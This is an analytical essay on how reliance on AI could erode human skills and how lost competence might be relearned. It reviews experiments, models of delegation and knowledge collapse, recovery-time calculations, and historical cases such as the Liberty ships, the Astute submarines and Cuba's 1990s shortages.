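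When entry-level training disappears, beginners never learn the skill. Accountancy firms train beginners by giving them routine tax returns. If AI does this work instead, a firm saves money immediately but runs short of experienced accountants perhaps 15 years later, when the beginners it didn't hire would have been running the office. Until then, the senior staff may be as skilled as ever, so testing them would not reveal the problem.

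Competition can keep people dependent on AI even when they have lost no skill, as with the freight company that could not afford to keep its dispatchers. A rule that applied to every firm would remove this pressure, but it would not train beginners.

Organizations also redesign their workplaces to suit the machines. A warehouse run by people keeps all its kettles on one shelf so that workers can remember where they are. Software can put each kettle wherever there is a gap, which saves space, but then even experienced workers can't find one without the software. To go back, the company would have to rearrange its stock as well as retrain its staff.

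Shutting AI down can also become more disruptive simply because AI is useful. Suppose a port's crews can unload 100 ships a month, and an AI-run system can unload 300. Over ten years the city grows until it needs the goods from all 300. Even if the crews practise every week and keep their skills, switching off the system would leave 200 ships a month that they couldn't unload. This resembles the entanglement that *Superintelligence Strategy* described. Sienicki and Sienicki add that institutions sharing the same models or infrastructure may fail together, in which case the city could not count on a neighbouring port for help.

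### Fifteen minutes with an AI assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments that tested for the beginnings of disuse. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online and analysed results from 1,058, after excluding people who failed an attention check or could not do the basic tasks.

In one experiment, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 and could get an answer just by asking. The researchers then removed it without warning. The control group worked alone throughout. On the last three problems, people who had used AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

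The method probably exaggerated the gap. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who could not do fractions could reach that score by using AI. As a result, they excluded 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. They fixed this in a second fractions experiment by testing everyone before anyone used AI, and the gap shrank. A third experiment used reading comprehension questions.

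| Task | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group / control) | Effect on solving | Skipped (AI group / control) | Effect on skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% | 0.10, not significant |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

The effects are in standard deviations, so −0.20 means the AI group's average was a fifth of a standard deviation lower. This is usually considered small, though it followed a session of only about 15 minutes.

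Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a lack of persistence, because participants knew that wrong answers carried no penalty. But participants' pay was fixed, so skipping didn't reduce it either. Someone who has just lost access to an AI assistant may be annoyed for three problems and work as hard as usual the next day.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the fractions experiment with a pretest, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and this subgroup later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use AI, so this comparison is weaker than the randomized one, although the groups had similar pretest scores.

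These experiments measured an immediate effect, so they don't show whether it lasts the rest of the day or grows with daily use. The control group had also just done a dozen problems unaided, so part of the gap may come from learning that the AI group missed.

They also didn't test whether people who have become less persistent choose AI more often afterwards, which would have to happen for dependence to reinforce itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that they might, because unaided work feels slower and harder once people are used to getting answers in seconds. The researchers could check this by inviting everyone back the next day, making AI optional, and counting how often each group used it.

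### Mathematicians and the missing first project

Mathematics is a good field in which to look for people losing the incentive to train, because AI became good at it so suddenly. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8, 2026. Of the 266 who answered a question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents replied before October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems.

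One of the written comments shows how training could disappear. The respondent's first paper began because an older student needed someone to do a simple but tedious calculation. The respondent learned a great deal from it and gained a mentor for the rest of the PhD. AI could now do that calculation easily. An older student who used it would save time and might never think about the beginner who missed a first project.

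Some comments also describe disuse and competition. A respondent who often asks AI to explain difficult arguments finds that each explanation makes it harder to work through the next argument alone. Another would strongly prefer never to use AI in mathematics but feels pressure to keep up with people who do. This respondent would strictly follow a rule on AI use if it applied to the whole field. A third imagines an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher.

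Established mathematicians who learned the subject without AI can judge AI's proofs and benefit from them, while students still have to decide whether the learning is worth the effort. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026), who has used AI to prove new theorems, calls it a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career". Baker also wants mathematicians to work out what they need to protect before it is irreversibly destroyed.

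The survey is weak evidence about how common these worries are. It spread through department mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check. It also recorded only what people expected to do, and many who expect to leave may stay. Some respondents were optimistic: one pointed out that calculators never stopped people who wanted to understand mathematics, and another thought the subject would attract a different crowd. Still, the survey suggests that people can change their plans for a demanding career within months, long before the profession runs out of experts.

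### An equation for skill and an equation for delegation

No experiment has followed people's reliance on AI for decades, so researchers have built mathematical models of what might happen. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use two quantities that range from 0 to 1. H is human capability, where 1 means full competence, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate. Capability changes according to:

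dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The term before the minus sign represents learning. People learn at a rate set by α, and only from the share of tasks they still do themselves, 1 − D. Learning slows as they approach full competence. It is also slow when they know very little, because new skills build on old ones, but a small constant, ε = 0.01, allows people with no skills to start learning. The term after the minus sign represents forgetting, which happens at rate β and increases with delegation.

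Delegation changes according to:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄.

K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when K exceeds their own capability, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The last term is social pressure, where δ is its strength and D̄ is how much the average person delegates.

In the equations, delegation reduces skill, which widens the gap between people and AI, which leads to more delegation. While K is below 1, a society can settle into either full competence with no delegation or complete delegation with no skill left. Both states are stable, meaning that the society returns to them after a small disturbance. Once K reaches 1, only complete delegation is stable.

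Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people who follow these rules with some random variation. When K was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, and at 0.16 when K was 0.90. They place a tipping point at about 0.85. By comparing AI models' scores on professional tests with those of human experts, they estimate that GPT-4 had reached a K of 0.86 by March 2023.

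The tipping point is a result of the simulation, and nobody has observed it in real people. In the equations, the competent state stays stable until K reaches 1, but random variation pushes the simulated people out of it sooner. They also start with an average skill of 0.8, so a threshold slightly above that may partly reflect the starting point. Park and colleagues say that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which they regard as a hypothesis.

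Even the rates need care. For example, doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to find growths in the bowel found 21% fewer when they worked without it, which gives:

β = −ln(1 − 0.21) / 12 ≈ 0.02 per week.

The model is bound to fit the data because it has one adjustable number and only one observation to match. Its rate for education is also questionable because it counts lower exam scores as forgetting. Students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17% lower in an exam than students who hadn't, but they may never have learned the material.

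A larger test uses school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The model fits the scores closely. But curricula, populations and much else changed in those years, and Park and colleagues accept that the data cannot establish a cause. A gradual decline in scores also cannot show that a sudden collapse will follow.

The model does help estimate how much practice people might need. With K at 0.90, making people do 20% of tasks without AI raised their final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people would still have less than a third of full competence. They needed to do 40% of tasks unaided to keep more than half. Frequent AI failures had a similar effect, because they forced people to practise. A hospital would do better to schedule practice than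 to rely on unexpected failures, which could harm patients.

### How long would recovery take?

Suppose the AI disappears. D is then zero, nobody forgets anything through delegation, and Park and colleagues' equation for skill becomes:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H).

If ε were zero, this would be logistic growth, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The time needed to get from a starting skill of H₀ to one half would be:

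t = (1/α) ln((1 − H₀)/H₀).

A society with a tenth of its skill left would take about 2.2/α to recover, and one with a hundredth would take 4.6/α. At low levels of skill, each further tenfold loss adds about 2.3/α. Recovery is therefore slow when little skill remains, but it becomes impossible only if skill reaches exactly zero.

The published model is not quite logistic, because ε is 0.01. The recovery time is then:

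t = [1/(α(1 + ε))] ln[(0.5 + ε)(1 − H₀) / (0.5(H₀ + ε))].

The last column of the table uses α = 0.05, the value in the simulations, and an assumed time unit of one year.

| Skill left | Time to one half if ε = 0 | Time to one half if ε = 0.01 | Years if ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2/α | 2.1/α | 42 |
| 1% | 4.6/α | 3.9/α | 78 |
| 0.1% | 6.9/α | 4.5/α | 90 |
| None | Never | 4.6/α | 92 |

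With ε included, even a society that has lost all its skill recovers, and it takes only a little longer than one that kept a thousandth of its skill.

Park and colleagues give inconsistent figures for recovery time. In their supplement, they write that recovery from zero skill would take about 2,000 units of time when α is 0.05, but the equation gives 92. The larger figure equals 1/(αε), which is based only on the very slow initial pace and leaves out how learning speeds up as people gain skill. In their main text, they give 77.8, which matches a start from 1%.

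They also warn that a society might need centuries to undo a decade of delegation. That would follow if the α of 0.013 they fitted to the school scores is a yearly rate, since 4.6/0.013 is about 350 years. But that α measures how slowly national averages moved. A child learns school mathematics in about ten years, and observed relearning times are a better guide to how quickly a society could recover.

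All these calculations assume that the AI is gone. If it is still available and better than the people who are trying to recover, they will start to delegate again. In the model, a society that had 10% of its skill left and cut delegation to 5% of tasks would soon return to complete dependence. People whose machines keep working could still learn, but the temptation to use the machines makes them more likely to stay dependent than people who survive the machines' failure.

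The equations may also understate how suddenly the last of a skill can disappear. They treat skill as a quantity that shrinks smoothly and never reaches zero, but expertise belongs to particular people. If 1,000 engineers once knew how to restart a power grid, 0.1% of that skill is one engineer, and her death would leave nobody who knows how. Recovery would then depend on whatever ε represents in practice, such as manuals, surviving equipment and experiments.

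### Two learners who start almost alike

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, study a similar loop in a single learner who adjusts her reliance according to results. Her skill is θ and the share of tasks she delegates is p:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²].

Here θₐ is the AI's skill, Δ is how quickly unused skill decays, and κ is how quickly the learner changes her habits. The squared terms are the expected errors of the learner and the AI, so she delegates more whenever the AI's expected error is smaller than hers.

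Suppose Ana and Ben both have a skill of 0.5, the same as the AI, and Δ is 2. Ana delegates 30% of her work and Ben delegates 37%. The first square bracket determines whether their skill rises or falls:

Ana: 0.70 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.30 × 0.5 = +0.05

Ben: 0.63 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.37 × 0.5 = −0.055.

Ana gets slightly better than the AI, so she delegates less, practises more and improves further, until she is fully skilled and stops using AI. Ben becomes slightly worse than the AI, delegates more and eventually loses the skill. At this level of skill, a delegation rate of one third separates the two outcomes.

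If Ana and Ben had kept their delegation rates fixed, she would have ended with a skill of 0.54 and he with 0.46. They end up so far apart only because each keeps adjusting that rate in response to recent results. Every adjustment improves the work at the time, so Ben has no obvious moment to stop.

Better AI makes Ben's outcome more common. If the AI's skill were 0.8, the boundary for someone with a skill of 0.5 would be at most 11%, and Ana would lose her skill too.

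Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a learner who starts out worse than the AI will do better work with its help at first, but will eventually do worse work than if she had never used it. The proof assumes that unaided practice eventually leads to perfect performance and that the AI always falls short of it. On a task where AI is better than any human could become, Ben's work might stay excellent after his own skill had gone. He would have no reason to regret his choice until he lost access to the AI.

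Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to human behaviour, so it cannot be used to estimate how many people resemble Ben. They also tried other versions, partly through simulation, and most still had two lasting outcomes. In the low-skill outcome, people keep more skill if they learn something by studying the AI's answers. If that learning is half as strong as the decay and the AI's skill is 0.9, a learner who delegates everything keeps a skill of 0.3. Huang and Vishnoi suggest a direct test in which researchers estimate the boundary from repeated tasks, then check whether learners who start on opposite sides of it diverge.

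### When private learning stops feeding shared knowledge

A person who works out how to fix a software fault may post the explanation online, where thousands of others can use it. If AI fixes the fault for her, she saves an afternoon but has no explanation to post. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this by-product of solving problems. In the model, people add to a common stock of general knowledge when they make an effort to solve their own problems, but they don't take that benefit into account because each person's contribution is tiny.

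X is the precision of the shared knowledge, so 1/X is how uncertain people are about the general facts. From one period to the next:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ².

Here, e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool their knowledge, and λ is how much their effort adds. The last term, Σ², is the uncertainty that builds up as the world changes and knowledge goes out of date.

For example, let X be 4, let learning add 1 to it each period, and let Σ² be 0.05. The new uncertainty is 1/5 + 0.05 = 0.25, so X stays at 1/0.25 = 4. If AI made people permanently halve their effort, X would settle at about 2.9. It would collapse to zero only if people cut their effort further as shared knowledge declined.

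They do so in the model because of what they gain from effort:

U = G(X)A + G(X)G(Y)B − eᶜ/c.

G(X) is the chance of getting the general facts right, and G(Y) is the chance of getting the details of one's own case right. A is the value of general knowledge alone, B is the extra value of having both, and the last term is the burden of effort. Accurate personal advice from AI raises Y without any effort on people's part, so they gain less from working things out themselves. A fall in X also makes effort less rewarding, because in the model the details of a case are useless without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who has recorded every symptom cannot treat a disease she doesn't understand.

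Whether this becomes a trap depends on the elasticity of effort (how strongly effort responds to reward), which here equals 1/(c − 1). If it is below 4, better personal advice reduces shared knowledge, but a society with a little left can rebuild it. If it is above 4, shared knowledge falls to zero in any society that starts with too little of it, and in every society once AI accuracy passes a critical level.

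An elasticity above 4 means that effort responds very strongly to reward. If the elasticity were 5, halving a worker's reward for effort would cut her effort by about 97%, all else equal, since (1/2)⁵ is 1/32. Acemoglu and colleagues call their work purely theoretical and do not estimate the elasticity for any profession. They note that in medicine, compulsory years of training would probably keep it low.

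For the dangerous case, they propose a policy in two phases. A regulator first withholds the AI's personal advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and rebuild their shared knowledge. Once there is enough shared knowledge, the regulator allows the advice again, but adds random errors if it is more accurate than the level that gives the greatest long-run benefit. The policy works only if it starts before shared knowledge falls below a certain level, because after that even a complete ban would not start a recovery.

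The policy would be harder to justify in a real hospital than in the model. Acemoglu and colleagues judge it by average welfare over an infinite future, which gives no weight to harm done during a ban of any finite length, including patients' deaths. A government would also struggle to defend deliberately making medical advice worse, especially if a neighbouring country did not. In their model, better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, so a government could begin with the gentler measure of paying experts to write up and check their solutions.

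### What the models measure and whom they leave out

The three models rest on very different amounts of data.

| Model | Measured in people | Built into the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Skill differences in four areas, and school scores in 15 countries | People delegate more when AI is better, and learn slowly when they know little |
| Huang and Vishnoi | Nothing | Reliance follows recent results, and unaided practice leads to perfection |
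| Acemoglu and colleagues | Nothing | Shared knowledge is a by-product of private effort, and personal advice is useless without it |

The existence of two lasting states belongs in the right-hand column for all three, since it follows from the equations.

The humanities scholar Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in Acemoglu and colleagues' model all have the same preferences and that each generation lives for only one period. Real societies contain older experts who spend much of their time teaching, correcting mistakes and maintaining other people's knowledge. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in human evolution helped to keep their grandchildren alive and pass on what they knew. Better AI advice gives these experts no reason to stop teaching, because they don't teach to solve a problem of their own.

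Robbins is right about the mathematics, because shared knowledge cannot settle at zero if some people always contribute. In the earlier example, if everyone stops contributing except older experts, who keep adding 5% of the original total, X settles at about 0.98, nearly a quarter of its original level. A few people can therefore preserve much more knowledge than their share of the contributions, although society could still be stuck at a low level of knowledge.

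Robbins calls the grandmothers' contribution a demographic fact, but demography determines only how many older people there are. Their expertise depends on the training they got as beginners. If accountancy firms stop hiring beginners, very few 70-year-olds will understand a tax return in 50 years' time. Overlapping generations would therefore delay a collapse by several decades. Varied preferences might prevent it, because some young people would learn the subject for its own sake.

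Acemoglu and colleagues also assume in their main model that AI gives personal advice but discovers nothing of general use. The solutions that OpenAI released in October 2026 show that this is no longer true in mathematics. In an extension of the model, a steady supply of machine-made discoveries keeps shared knowledge above zero, just as Robbins's experts would. This is reassuring about shared knowledge, but less so about people's competence. One of the young mathematicians compared an AI-generated proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks, which a person can cross safely without learning why it had to be built there.

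In the other two models, people hand over whatever AI does better and then lose the skill. Neither model allows for people who practise because they enjoy it, such as chess players. The assumption about handing over tasks is more realistic for employers, who usually care more about the result than about who produced it.

In other respects the models may be too optimistic. None of them includes warehouses that only software can navigate or cities that have grown too large for their dock workers to supply, and the recovery calculation assumes that a society can switch off its AI instantly and without difficulty. A hospital could measure that difficulty by running one ward without AI for a week every year. If the number of extra staff needed to treat the same number of patients rose each time, dependence would be deepening, even if every doctor still passed their exams.

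## Could lost competence be relearned in time?

People who have lost an essential skill have to recover it before they run out of stored food, spare parts, working machines or experts who can teach it. The models of dependence give recovery times anywhere from decades to centuries, depending on a learning rate that nobody has measured well, so real cases of relearning are a better guide.

Suppose an AI system runs a city's waterworks and the system's supplier shuts down. The utility has enough spare parts for 18 months. It needs 30 people to run the works by hand, but training takes three years and the only qualified instructor can teach ten people at a time. With these invented numbers, the first ten operators qualify 18 months after the parts run out, even if training starts immediately. If the same instructor teaches everyone, the last ten qualify after nine years.

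The utility could ration water and run half its pumps, which might make the parts last 36 months, just long enough for the first ten trainees to qualify. If two of them then became instructors, the utility would be fully staffed after six years instead of nine. Or it could split the work into narrow jobs that each take six months to learn. The instructor could then train all 30 operators, in three groups of ten, in 18 months, just as the parts ran out. But few of them would understand the waterworks as a whole, the same problem the technicians in Forster's story had.

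An early start would also help. People relearn in time if:

delay before they start + time to learn < time the supplies last.

If the machines keep working, nobody has to worry about the parts, but the instructor still gets older. If she is 60 and plans to retire at 65, the utility has to start a three-year course within two years for her to teach all of it. Once she retires, trainees would have only her notes.

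A retired operator might need only some practice to do the job again, while a new recruit needs a course and a teacher. If nobody alive has ever done the work, people have to work out how to do it from records, old equipment and experiments.

### People who once had the skill

In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how much he remembered of something by how much faster he could relearn it. This is called the savings effect. For *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015), Dros spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists of nonsense syllables. After 20 minutes, he needed 16.3 repetitions to relearn what had first taken 30.8, a saving of 47%. After 31 days, he needed 28.2 instead of 29.4, a saving of 4%.

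Nonsense syllables are unusually easy to forget because they have no meaning. People retain physical skills much better. In the early 1900s the psychologist Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. He relearned faster than he had first learned, as did others who tried similar experiments. One of them retested his typing when he was over 80, 50 years after he first learned it.

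Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, tested 25 medical students who had taken an eight-hour course in sewing under magnification. Each student put 12 stitches in a silicone tube six millimetres wide. The median time was 28.5 minutes just after the course and 34.1 minutes a year later, so the students had kept about 76% of the speed they gained. After a short break they tried again and were as fast as they had been just after the course. About half an hour of practice restored a speed that had taken eight hours to reach, a time saving of more than 90%.

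The median score for the quality of their work fell from 9 out of 12 to 7 during the year and only partly recovered on the second attempt. The task was fairly easy, and the students had a warm-up before the earlier tests but not before the one-year test. Schildt and colleagues therefore think the real loss of skill may have been smaller than it first appeared.

Larger reviews also find that accuracy suffers more than speed. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and his colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles. People who had not used a skill for more than a year performed 1.4 standard deviations worse on average, enough to move a typical performer to about the 8th percentile of the original group. Only 2% of the results covered such a long gap. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. Without practice, people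 lost half their improvement in accuracy after 6.5 months and half their improvement in speed after about 13 months.

These averages measure how well people perform after a break, but not how long they need to recover their skills. They still suggest that the waterworks should be careful about putting retired operators straight back in charge. A wrong chlorine dose could make thousands of people ill, which is a more serious problem than a slow adjustment.

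Regular practice prevents much of this loss. *Surgery and technical skill decay* describes an experiment in which people without surgical experience learned two basic tasks. Those who kept practising maintained their skill for six months, while those who stopped were worse after three months and worse still after six. Regular drills in manual operation could likewise help waterworks staff keep their skills.

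### Learning from people who still know

An organization can lose a skill while many of its former experts are still alive, because they changed jobs or nobody trained their successors. How quickly it recovers the skill depends heavily on whom it can ask for help.

American shipbuilding in the Second World War is the most encouraging case. The United States had built few ocean-going cargo ships for most of the previous two decades, but between 1941 and 1945 its yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, simple cargo vessels based on a British design. The first took 244 days to build, and the average later fell to about 42 days, even though many of the workers had never been inside a shipyard before.

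A government service called Training Within Industry taught supervisors to train newcomers by dividing a job into steps, demonstrating each step, watching the newcomer try it and checking again later. More than 1.6 million people had completed its courses by the end of the war. When factories ran short of lens grinders, who usually trained for about five years, the service found that much of their work consisted of simpler tasks that newcomers could learn in months. The waterworks could do the same with its narrow jobs, as long as somebody still understood the whole process well enough to divide it up.

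The shipyards' record makes learning look faster than it was. In 2001 the economist Peter Thompson used archival records to show that new equipment and lower quality explained a significant part of the improvement other economists attributed to practice. Some of the hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two. America also started with welders, steel mills, construction companies that had built large dams, and shipbuilders who remembered the previous war, so the newcomers were learning a trade that other people already knew.

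The US Navy had an easier task when it returned to navigating by the stars. The Naval Academy dropped its full course in celestial navigation in the late 1990s because satellite navigation was far more accurate and easier to use. In 2015 it brought back short lessons because an enemy might jam the satellite signals or attack the ships' computers. Sextants and printed almanacs were still available, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, so the Navy could restart lessons quickly, though a few lessons aren't enough to make someone an expert navigator.

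Britain found it much harder to start building a new kind of submarine. After the Vanguard class, which carries the country's nuclear missiles, it waited too long before starting the Astute class of attack submarines. RAND, an American research organization, interviewed people who had worked on the program and found that design and construction skills had atrophied. The Ministry of Defence had not expected this and had allowed no time or money for rebuilding the skills. By 2009 the program was nearly five years late and more than £1 billion over budget.

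Lost skill was only one cause. The ministry had also cut its own professional staff and handed responsibilities to companies that were not ready for them. It also wrongly expected new design software to save labor. Electric Boat, an American company that had kept designing submarines, eventually helped with the work.

| | Liberty ships | Celestial navigation | Astute submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
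| People who could teach | Experienced shipbuilders and supervisors | Instructors at other schools | Remaining British staff and Electric Boat |
| Related skills | Welding, steelmaking and construction | Other forms of navigation | Other shipbuilding, but few close substitutes |
| Tools | New yards and a simple design | Sextants and almanacs | Existing yard, but unfamiliar design software |
| Money and urgency | Enormous wartime budget | Little money needed, no emergency | Large budget, but little urgency after the Cold War |
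| Result | Mass production within about two years | Lessons resumed quickly | Long delay and high extra cost |

Money and urgency helped the Liberty program, but it would have achieved much less without people who could weld and teach. The Astute program had a large budget, but it could not give a new recruit ten years of experience in submarine design. Simple products also made the skills easier to learn. A trainee can learn to use a sextant without knowing how to make one, whereas a submarine designer has to understand how thousands of parts affect one another.

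An article on building better submarines (U.S. Naval Institute, 2012) similarly recommended that organizations document what they learn, reinforce it and use it in later programs, because design and construction skills fade unless people deliberately maintain them. This advice would be useful to any industry that hands its work to AI. But all three recoveries relied on competent people elsewhere, whom an enfeebled world would not have.

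### Rebuilding from records

Several writers are optimistic about recovery even after a disaster that destroys most of civilization. In *The Knowledge* (2014), the scientist Lewis Dartnell describes how survivors could make essential things from scratch. He told 80,000 Hours that a few key ideas could spare them centuries of trial and error. His favorite example is germ theory, the idea that tiny organisms cause disease. Survivors who knew this could build a microscope to see the organisms. Dartnell tried an early step, making glass in a weekend from sand, soda ash and materials such as seashells.

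In a 2020 analysis on the EA Forum, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez argued that even very severe disasters would probably not lead to extinction. Survivors would have a "grace period" of between one and ten years in which they could live on leftover supplies and learn to farm, hunt or fish. They would also have separate chances to succeed. In one of her calculations, eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is:

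0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 3,000.

The philosopher William MacAskill is also fairly optimistic. In the end notes to *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that knowledge of industrial processes would very likely survive a collapse, making a second industrial revolution easier than the first. In a video based on the book, A Happier World considers a disaster that kills 99% of people. The 80 million survivors would probably include engineers, chemists and people who could farm.

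Much of this optimism depends on adults who have practised the necessary skills, and an enfeebled society would lack such adults. Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and expects that at least a tenth of them could keep feeding themselves after a disaster. If machines had run their farms for several generations before the disaster, hardly anyone would have these skills. Suppose 100,000 people can run a power grid. A disaster that killed 99% of people at random would leave about 1,000 of them. An enfeebled world of eight billion people might have none.

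The grace period could also be much shorter if machines failed without first killing anyone, because far more people would need food while they learned to farm. If warehouses held enough food to feed eight billion people for four months, the same food could in principle feed 80 million for 33 years, though much of it would spoil. The groups trying to relearn farming might also all fail for the same reason. If there were an even chance that nobody anywhere could learn to farm quickly enough, the chance of total failure would be at least 50%, however many groups tried.

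In his notes, MacAskill warns against comparing a society after a collapse with an earlier society of the same size. He was healthy at 20 kilograms when he was six, but he would die if his weight fell to that now. Medieval villagers could live without electric pumps because they had grown up without them and had built their villages accordingly. People in a modern city would have neither advantage if the pumps stopped.

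Rodriguez discusses explorers who died in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior, near Aboriginal communities who knew how to find and prepare food there. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha people took him in. Burke and Wills had seen local people eat flour made from a fern called nardoo and tried to copy it, but they did not know every step that made it nourishing and probably did not prepare it safely.

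An enfeebled society would have some advantages over the survivors of a nuclear war. Its libraries, roads and factories might be intact, and it could have millions of healthy workers. They could take old machines apart and copy them. A mechanical pump would be easier to copy than an AI controller, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that a person cannot read like a wiring diagram. But they would not need the controller if they could work the pump by hand.

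There are many books, but they would help less than one might expect. Dartnell points out that libraries mostly explain how people do things now, not how a beginner could get from simple tools to modern industry. He would put his own book, *The Knowledge*, in his bunker, but says its 300 pages contain only a tiny part of what survivors would need. In a draft written in 2019 and 2020 and later posted on the EA Forum, Rodriguez accepts that books are poor at teaching tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts struggle to put into words. She expects recovery to become much harder once everyone who saw the old systems working has died.

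She gives Roman concrete as a troubling example, because builders largely lost the technique while the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. She thinks modern people have an advantage because they have so many books. But the Roman architect Vitruvius had described how to make concrete, and copies of his work survived the Middle Ages. Builders also needed suitable materials, practice and a reason to use the technique.

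Rodriguez's best guess was that recovering modern technology would take between 100 and 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess was between 1,000 and 33,000. She put the chance of eventual recovery at 97% to 99.99%. She warns that the draft is out of date and that she now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely. Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, commented on A Happier World's video that an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but can't be ruled out.

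Even Rodriguez's longest estimate of recovery time is much too short to count as permanent stagnation, but recovery after 100 years would not help people who needed clean water within 18 months. A society could therefore relearn lost skills far too late to prevent mass death but early enough to preserve most of humanity's long-term potential.

### Could AI teach people to do without it?

AI could be an excellent teacher for people who want to take back work from AI systems while those systems are still running. In a 2025 study by Gregory Kestin and his colleagues, 194 physics students at Harvard University learned about twice as much from a specially designed AI tutor as from a class with human instructors, usually in less time. The experiment covered only two lessons, so it does not show that AI could teach a whole profession. But a tutor that is always available would help a town with only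 one instructor.

Suppose that half of the waterworks' three-year course is theory and half is supervised practice. If an AI tutor can teach the theory to all 30 trainees at once and in half the time, they finish it in nine months. The human instructor still has to supervise ten people at a time for 18 months, so the three groups qualify after 27, 45 and 63 months. The full staff is ready in just over five years instead of nine, but the first group still qualifies nine months after the spare parts run out. Good simulators could save more time, and so could an AI tutor that taught former operators to supervise trainees.

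Trainees would also have to ask the tutor for hints rather than answers, a difference that seemed to matter in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The waterworks could require unaided exams, but people would still need a reason to enrol, because a better tutor makes a skill easier to learn without making it more valuable to an employer who can use AI instead.

An AI tutor cannot help if the breakdown disables it too, unless people have prepared. They could keep a smaller AI model on a solar-powered laptop, which might teach them for several years before the equipment failed. They could also use the larger systems, while these still worked, to write the kind of step-by-step manual that Dartnell wants, then print it. They would need to test the manual on beginners who had no other help. The Future Fund, a charity that closed in 2022, had wanted to support similar "civilizational recovery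 drills", in which people would rebuild industrial technology using only what survivors would have.

An untrustworthy tutor is a harder problem, because people who lack a skill struggle to notice mistakes in how it is taught. They can check some lessons, like the sums in Asimov's "The Feeling of Power". A trainee at the waterworks can test an explanation of a pump by running the pump. But if the tutor gives wrong advice about a once-in-fifty-years flood, the trainees may not find out until the flood arrives. They could compare the advice with old manuals or ask an independently built AI system, though that system might have learned the same mistake. The utility would be much safer with a few engineers who had learned from other people and could check the lessons before anyone relied on them.

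## What happened to societies suddenly cut off from technology?

No country has yet lost AI after coming to depend on it completely, so the closest evidence comes from societies that lost something else, such as fuel, electricity, an empire's economy, or one AI product among many. In most of these cases, people ran out of supplies but still knew how to use them. An enfeebled society would have plenty of fuel but nobody who could run a farm without AI.

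### Cuba's tractors without fuel

In the 1980s Cuba farmed with Soviet oil, machinery and fertilizer, and paid for them largely with sugar. According to *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances*, the collapse of the Soviet bloc and the American embargo together cut Cuba's foreign trade by 80%. The country had been importing about half the food it needed, and the food energy available per person fell by 40%.

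Cuba's shortage built up over several years. *Population-wide weight loss and regain in relation to diabetes burden* (Franco, Bilal and colleagues, 2013) dates the worst of it to 1991–95, when motor transport almost disappeared and farms and factories went back to manual labor. People walked or cycled, many on the million or more bicycles the government bought from China. *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans* summarizes surveys in Havana and Cienfuegos, which found that people's daily intake fell 36%, from 2,899 calories in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993.

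Cuban farmers roughly doubled their number of working oxen during the 1990s. Mechanization had greatly reduced the number of working animals, but small private farmers had never given them up, so they could train both young oxen and new drivers. An ox needs no diesel or imported parts, although it ploughs much more slowly than a tractor and takes months to train. If every Cuban farm had used only tractors for three generations, the country would have had to find the animals, harnesses and teachers abroad when it could hardly pay for food.

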